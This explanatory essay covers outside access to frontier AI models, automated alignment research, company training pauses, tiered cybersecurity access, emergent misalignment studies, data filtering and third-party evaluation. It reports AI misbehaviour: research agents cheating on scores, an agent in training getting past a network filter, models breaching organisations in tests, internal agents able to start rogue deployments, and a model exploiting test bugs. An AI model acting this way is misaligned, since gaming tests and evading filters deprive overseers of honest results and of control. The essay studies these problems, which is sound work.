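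### Safety research by the companies' own models

Companies have begun to use AI agents for some of their safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models could help to align themselves and their successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents design training methods to fix ten known faults. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and Wen is at Berkeley.

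For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel to fix it in a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could read what the others had tried. This went on for up to 48 hours.

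Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 53 per cent. So an agent couldn't do well by fixing a fault on only some of the tests.

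The agents improved the scores for all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly preserved general ability, although Chen and colleagues checked only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 per cent for six human researchers, but Anthropic puts it only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal.

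Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had no chance to test and improve their ideas. It sees the result as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and that researchers at frontier companies might have done better than the 28. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the reported results came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a later model might.

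A smaller experiment came closer to production training. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The paper claims only that the solution needed two to three orders of magnitude less data than published procedures for open-weight models. The result may overstate Sonnet 5's success, because the model was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent. Production training also has to correct far more than ten faults.

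Outsiders could repeat the main experiment using software that Anthropic has published. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 per fault, plus chip rental. Outsiders could not repeat the Opus 4.8 experiment, because only Anthropic has the early checkpoint. A developer can also use its newest model for research before anyone else has access to it.

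A less prominent result of the study suggests that this advantage could grow. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. If that holds for harder problems, safety research will depend less on good ideas and more on access to the best models and plenty of computing power. Outside researchers have plenty of ideas but much less of that access, so more of the work would probably move inside the companies.

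The agents still depended on public research. Some 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique, and in a single trial the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent without the literature survey. The agents also needed people to build the benchmarks, and had no target without one. If companies responded to automation by publishing less, they would eventually deprive their own agents of research to build on.

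### A promise withdrawn

A company that supplies safety voluntarily can also stop. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

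Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost adds that Anthropic cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Askell and colleagues described this difficulty. Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when a company doesn't lose much by being careful alone, and Anthropic had evidently decided that it would lose too much.

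Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and rules for having outsiders review them. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks than before, even though Anthropic has promised less about what it will do in response.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. The second conclusion seems too strong, because a company may keep a promise for years before doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and the safeguards it builds in the meantime are real. But the pledge to pause mattered mainly for the situation in which pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage,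 and Anthropic withdrew it because of that disadvantage. Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often, with four versions in the first 20 months and another four between February and May 2026.

### Training paused anyway

Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Engadget reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI had slowed the model's development, while Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that it had delayed the model's release.

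On 18 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes similar steps. The company halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

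By 25 September OpenAI had decided on a second, broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and operation in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

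A company that gives up a planned release sacrifices something for safety, so voluntary provision is more than publicity. But these pauses differ from the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which would have stopped the company before it built something it couldn't make safe. Most of the 2026 pauses came after models had misbehaved, and the companies themselves chose what to stop and for how long. The companies also bore some of the harm from those incidents, through bad publicity and awkward questions from officials. In theory, that should lead them to spend more on safety, but there is less reason to expect them to pause over a danger that would fall mainly on other people.

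### Defenders first

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI initially gave access only to a small group of vetted security professionals, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic releases its most capable security models in much the same way. Restricting access makes the protection a club good.

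Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the first large programme to give selected organisations access to a model. In April 2026, about 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could scan their own software. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after working with the first partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the American government.

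A Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026) found in late April that several American banks already had access to Anthropic's advanced cyber model, while European banks were still hoping for it. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) warned that the access policy could leave Europe more exposed to attacks and more dependent on American suppliers. Payment Expert (2026) understood that no institution based in Europe was in the group with access, although the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, would probably see the group's findings.

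OpenAI saw an opportunity and wrote to the European Commission. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that by November the company's models had reached NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. The Europeans Anthropic had left out could turn to a rival, which would have been impossible if there were only one developer.

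OpenAI and Anthropic now sort cybersecurity defenders into tiers. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Anthropic announced its tiers on 6 October, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes them.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations | General models without the outer misuse filters | The model itself still refuses most advanced attack work |
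| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations with more specialised work | Models trained for security research | A few selected customers get the newest model first |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations of many kinds, including universities and hospitals, and individuals with a record of finding flaws | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | Most offensive work |
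| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group of verified organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Anthropic reviews cases with the American government |

A user's access tier greatly affects what they can do. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent with the ordinary filters and 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue. In Anthropic's test of 50 attack scenarios with Claude Opus 5.5, Defense Access blocked 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, which blocked none, the model completed 34.

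The developer chooses the members in both cases. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and asks for legal assurances. Since September, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys. Organisations that can't join may still benefit through a member. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which can use the models on their customers' behalf but can't pass on access. This extends the protection to more organisations, but it also gives the chosen partners a service their competitors can't offer, so a developer's safety decisions affect which companies win business.

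### Does the head start work?

The argument for restriction is that finding a flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it. If a developer released such a model to everyone, attackers could start using new flaws immediately, while defenders would still have to write, test and distribute the fixes. Early access lets defenders start first. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, calls this a practical response, and OpenAI writes that the time before attackers have similar tools is shrinking.

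The head start is useful only if repairs keep up with discoveries. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Accounts differ on how many have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying the trade publication CyberScoop, says the software's owners have patched them all. The Indian Express reports only that Mozilla has begun to release Firefox fixes and that OpenAI has sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A club good can produce a public good here, because a released fix protects everyone who installs it.

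Restriction also does little good if attackers already have something nearly as capable. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, the limits mainly slow down people who follow the rules. Their complaint is more convincing for routine work than for the hardest tasks, where the restricted models are probably still ahead, though nobody outside the companies can easily measure by how much.

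O'Shei's main objection is that large companies have the resources to qualify for access, but they rely on open-source code maintained by volunteers who have no security budget and may face automated attacks without the same tools. Since October, Anthropic has let open-source maintainers apply for access, and an OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company devotes significant computing power to finding and patching open-source flaws for free. But a maintainer still has to check each proposed patch, and a model can produce patches much faster than a volunteer can read them.

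## What can outside researchers contribute without frontier models of their own?

Outside researchers can't train a frontier model, and most don't qualify for the programmes that give selected organisations early access to one. They can still find faults in released models, and build and test safeguards on smaller models. How much they can learn about the newest models depends on what the developers let them see and change.

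### What each kind of access permits

Most researchers can only send a model questions and read its answers, which is called black-box access. This is enough to find harmful answers and test jailbreaks. But nobody can ask every question, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. The company's filters also interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how hard it was for independent testers to rank Claude Fable 5, which refused 9 per cent of the questions on one difficult exam. Fable ranked at or near the top when an older model's answers replaced its refusals, but fell considerably when testers counted refusals as failures.

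Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. When a company offers this through an interface, outside researchers upload the examples, the company trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the researchers can query the copy without having its parameters. They can run controlled experiments by training two copies on slightly different examples and comparing them. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model doesn't show when asked ordinary questions.

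Anyone who has a model's parameters, or weights, can look inside the model while it runs and change whatever they like. Training records can help explain a fault and suggest where to look for others.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort these possibilities into a taxonomy in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They wrote it for outside evaluators, but most of it applies to researchers too. The taxonomy separates three aspects of access: access to the model, information about the model, and time. More of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, some hidden triggers are very hard to find without looking inside the model, even for someone who has all the training data. They combine the three into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

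| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: questions and answers, including the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version without safety training, and filters switched off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word | White-box: the model's internal activity, custom training methods, direct access to the filters |
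| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards and how well they perform | Deployment settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What it gains | Basic assurance, obvious faults | Hidden abilities, more precise estimates, targeted attacks on safeguards | Faults that questions miss entirely, checks on the company's own results |

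Word probabilities help outside researchers study rare answers. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer on average once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester can also read the probabilities and knows the answer's wording in advance, they may be able to estimate the risk directly.

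Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. METR later got access at Anthropic much like an employee's, but it still excludes the model's architecture. An academic with an ordinary account has much less access than AL1, although a fine-tuning interface provides one part of AL2. Someone studying an open-weight model has deeper access to the model than most evaluators get, but often has very little information about how the developer trained it.

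### A fault found through a fine-tuning interface

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) depended on this kind of access. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw, then asked the models questions unrelated to code. The models began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. So the flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and the context in which the model supplies it seems to matter.

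Other researchers have since repeated the experiment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), an August 2024 version of GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six benchmarks after the same training. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general test of alignment.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with copies of each, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code. Every version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. The researchers needed OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to train the GPT models and publicly released weights to train the Qwen models.

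In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the finding and then tried training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than the original insecure code, and subtly wrong answers were slightly worse than obviously wrong ones. This matters because a business could easily fine-tune a model on subtly wrong material without noticing. The researchers could also examine GPT-4o's internals, which outsiders couldn't, and they linked the effect to features that represent personas. The division of labour worked well here, because outsiders found the problem and a company with deeper access helped to explain it in public.

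OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning interface. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. Active customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. The company says more advanced models make fine-tuning less necessary, as Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The decision may be unrelated to safety research, but anyone who wants to run the experiment on OpenAI's later models will need to arrange fine-tuning access some other way.

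Existing fine-tuned copies will work only until OpenAI retires the model they were built from. It scheduled one early version of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Once a closed model is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

### A safeguard built from scratch

Companies usually add safeguards after a model has acquired its knowledge. If the model's weights are open, an attacker can typically remove these safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model would resist this tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so the project was partly governmental.

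They trained their own models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). First they removed text related to biological threats, using a filter with two stages:

1. A program looked for 6,178 specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the main training set, went straight through.
2. A small language model read the rest and decided which to remove.

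In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the first stage had caught.

The filter was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues measured the computation for one training run as

8.32 × parameters × tokens = 8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took about 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 per cent of that.

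O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. It was a poor test because many of the answers could be guessed. Three other models all guessed the answers to 32 per cent of the questions without seeing the questions, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They removed the guessable questions.

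| Model | All questions | Without guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Two-stage filter in the last phase of training only, strict filter before it | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strict filter throughout | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models still scored above chance here, but they scored about at chance on a harder version that didn't let them compare the options. Their general abilities didn't noticeably decline.

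More importantly, the filtered models withstood attacks in which the researchers trained them on the missing biology. They resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not a lot of training in absolute terms, as one attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on, since the stand-in test and its datasets alone cost over $200,000 to make.

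Filtering has other weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a web search. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but an attack that combined further training with supplied information defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which had worked in a smaller demonstration by Anthropic, but found no convincing benefit at this scale. Publishing that failure was useful because a company would have had little commercial reason to do so.

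Even this project relied on frontier companies for some of its tools. Meta's Llama helped compile the list of terms, and Anthropic's Claude wrote some of the test questions.

It's hard to tell whether companies changed anything in response. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering their training data at around the same time, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. The outside researchers published their code, models and most of their data, so other developers can copy the method whether or not the largest companies learned anything from it.

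### Which findings carry over to frontier models?

O'Brien and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024, put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. The gap in late 2026 could be quite different, and it depends on what one measures. Closed models that outsiders can fine-tune may be further behind the frontier than open-weight models are. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which appeared in May 2026, used a version of GPT-4o that was then about 21 months old. An open-weight model can therefore be a better guide to the frontier than an old model from a frontier company.

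Researchers have found emergent misalignment in models from several companies, so it seems fairly widespread, but it isn't universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites one study that found none in Qwen3-32B, though *Persona-Model Collapse* found it in a larger Qwen3 model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models that started out better aligned tended to lose more of that alignment (a correlation of −0.60). This would be worrying for carefully aligned frontier models, but the researchers caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

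*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more worrying result. Researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary examples of good behaviour and trained the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on it. The model looked aligned on the standard tests, whatever the mixture. The misalignment came back when its instructions mentioned coding, and it was worse when the mixture had contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. Outsiders can warn developers about this problem, but they can't check whether a frontier model has it, because they don't know what was in its training data or which context might trigger the misalignment.

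*Deep Ignorance* is harder to extend to frontier models. A much more capable model might infer the missing facts from general science, and many current models can search the web for them. Finding out whether filtering still works would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the filter. Outsiders also can't verify a company's claim to have filtered its data just by questioning the model, since a model that lacks the knowledge can give the same answers as one trained to withhold it. Fine-tuning would help tell them apart, because it usually restores hidden knowledge faster than it teaches missing knowledge.

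Outside research is generally better at showing that something can go wrong than at showing that a particular frontier model is safe. One clear example is enough to establish a danger, but evidence of safety has to come from the model people actually use.

### What a small budget buys

Each training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 H100 chips, or roughly 15,600 chip-hours. The computing contract for all the runs came to $476,000, a large sum for a university department. By Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, all of OpenAI's chips together could do one of these runs in about half a minute. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, and one of the 17-hour attacks used only 34 chip-hours. A small group can therefore run many experiments on finished models but very few on how models first learn.

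Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions and says universities are essentially unable to use state-of-the-art systems built on their own research. He accepts that even a well-funded research commons would have less money than the largest companies, but thinks scarcity could push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook. *Deep Ignorance* gives him some support, since its filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. But scarcity doesn't help with questions that researchers can study only with a very large model, and automated researchers may make computing power matter even more.

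### Programmes and terms of service

Some companies recruit outside researchers to test their models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets applicants for a network of "red team" researchers, who attack its models to find weaknesses. OpenAI commissions the work, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. These programmes can produce good work, but researchers who wait for a commission don't choose the question. Betley and colleagues needed only an ordinary customer's fine-tuning access to test whether training GPT-4o on bad code would make it malicious, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have commissioned that study.

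Researchers outside such programmes have to worry about the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Someone testing whether a model will help with a weapon sends much the same messages as someone who wants the weapon, and the company may close either account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that this implicit threat of a ban discourages safety research. It is hard to measure how much research is lost this way, because studies that people were afraid to start go unrecorded.

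Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic enforced this in Fable 5 by secretly weakening answers, the practice Konwinski objected to. Willison quotes the system card on the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. But the safeguard targeted requests about frontier AI development, so AI researchers were likely to be among those affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Anthropic later made the safeguard visible but didn't remove it. This is still a real improvement for research, because scientists can count refusals but can't correct for answers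 that were secretly weakened.

### Safe harbor and flaw disclosure

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies give good-faith researchers a "safe harbor". The legal part would be a promise not to sue, and the technical part would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Computer security already has something similar. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's account of the proposal, OpenAI, Google and Meta paid outsiders for reports of security flaws and offered some legal protection, but that protection didn't cover safety research, such as work on harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers whose findings might embarrass either company couldn't be sure of protection.

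*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, dealt with how flaws are reported after researchers find them. It proposed standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers; company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them; and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a report sent to one company protects only that company's users.

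Progress since then looks patchy. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside evaluation. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing, building on one that many organisations had adopted for ordinary software. The new standard protects researchers only if a system's owner adopts it, and it isn't clear that any frontier developer has.

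A company that adopts a safe harbor protects researchers from punishment but gives them no new access, and its filters will still block many of their tests. Companies can also reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Rules agreed in advance would help, and so would having someone outside the company judge disputed cases.

### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies have sensible reasons for limiting access. Someone with deep access might steal a model's weights or work out its design, and even word probabilities can reveal details of its size and architecture. Information about training data could help competitors, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A version of the model without safety training could help a malicious user with a cyberattack. Supervising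 outsiders also takes staff time.

Each of these is a reason to limit some kinds of access, but none justifies refusing all of them.

| Reason | Where it is strongest | What a company could still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Downloadable weights, unlimited word probabilities | Fine-tuning and limited internal measurements on the company's own servers |
| Trade secrets | Full details of how the company chose and prepared its data | Topics excluded, rough proportions of risky material |
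| Misuse | Models without safety training, working attacks on filters | Accounts for vetted researchers that expire and keep a record of use |
| Staff time | Long projects designed for one evaluator | Standard terms and a single contact person |

The security argument is weak against fine-tuning through an interface, because the weights never leave the company. Misuse is a stronger objection, since an attacker could use the same interface to weaken a model's safeguards. But OpenAI sold this service to ordinary customers for years, and vetted researchers presumably pose less risk than those customers. The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed training data, because the information is valuable and a company can't take it back once someone has seen it. Technical tools may eventually let outsiders test data or models without seeing them, though Charnock and colleagues say the tools still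 need to become more efficient and easier to use.

They argue that existing safeguards would probably make AL2 safe enough, and point out that companies already accept some outside assessments that no law requires. This shows that companies see some benefit in being examined, but they may have agreed only to the least burdensome examinations. The proposed safeguards, such as interviewing evaluators and supervising them in a locked room, are also easier to apply to a few contractors than to hundreds of academics.

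Non-disclosure agreements, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for protecting secrets, also create a problem for researchers. An evaluator can still do useful work under such an agreement, because the developer can act on a confidential report. But if an academic can't publish, the result is a club good that other researchers can't check or build on. Graded access for research would therefore need an agreement that protects specific secrets, such as a working jailbreak or the details of a dataset, but lets the researcher publish the finding.

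## Can outside evaluators check a company that decides what they see?

Third-party evaluators usually see more of a frontier developer than academics do, because they accept its conditions. Some have used that access to publish conclusions the developer probably didn't want. But the developer picks the evaluators, decides which systems and staff they may see, and can usually remove confidential evidence from the published report. These terms vary widely between arrangements, and the best ones have improved quickly.

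### From testing models to reviewing companies

Much of the public record comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI systems can do without human help. METR began as ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to *Updates*, its dated list of posts.

Another list, in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has 15 entries for model evaluations, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers did not take part.

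Other evaluators had similar arrangements. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model might deceive its developers. Its *18-month update* (2024) describes how the group tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published a detailed paper alongside the company's system card. Evaluators have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days for such tests, and some have had no access before release.

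A short test can end before the developer has finished changing the product. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI then said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

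In 2025 evaluators also began to review risk reports, in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The first was a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Reviewing a risk report lets evaluators examine the developer's reasoning, which they can't do by testing the model alone.

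METR has criticized some of what it read. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, it was more critical of Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. This criticism doesn't mean that METR thought the models were dangerous.

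Anthropic's case relied heavily on evidence it had not published, including internal research tests and a staff survey on the use of its models. In the May review, METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Four companies in one report

In November 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time. It published the first result, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on 19 May. The report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

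Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

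METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. In a later progress report, METR (2026) added that the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, although the monitoring varied in quality.

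The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements but says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. It let companies redact or anonymise their information, and told readers only where it judged that a redaction mattered a good deal to the conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

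The most serious weakness was probably that a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it had approved the use of its information. If one assessment in five would reveal a serious problem, and half of the companies in that position withdrew, only one in nine of the remaining assessments would report one, and the industry would look safer than it was. The agreement was designed so that readers wouldn't know if a company had withdrawn from this pilot, though nothing suggests that one did.

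### OpenAI's right of approval

The terms were weaker again when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review was only meant to catch confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

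Cheating also caused a technical problem for the evaluation. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
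|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

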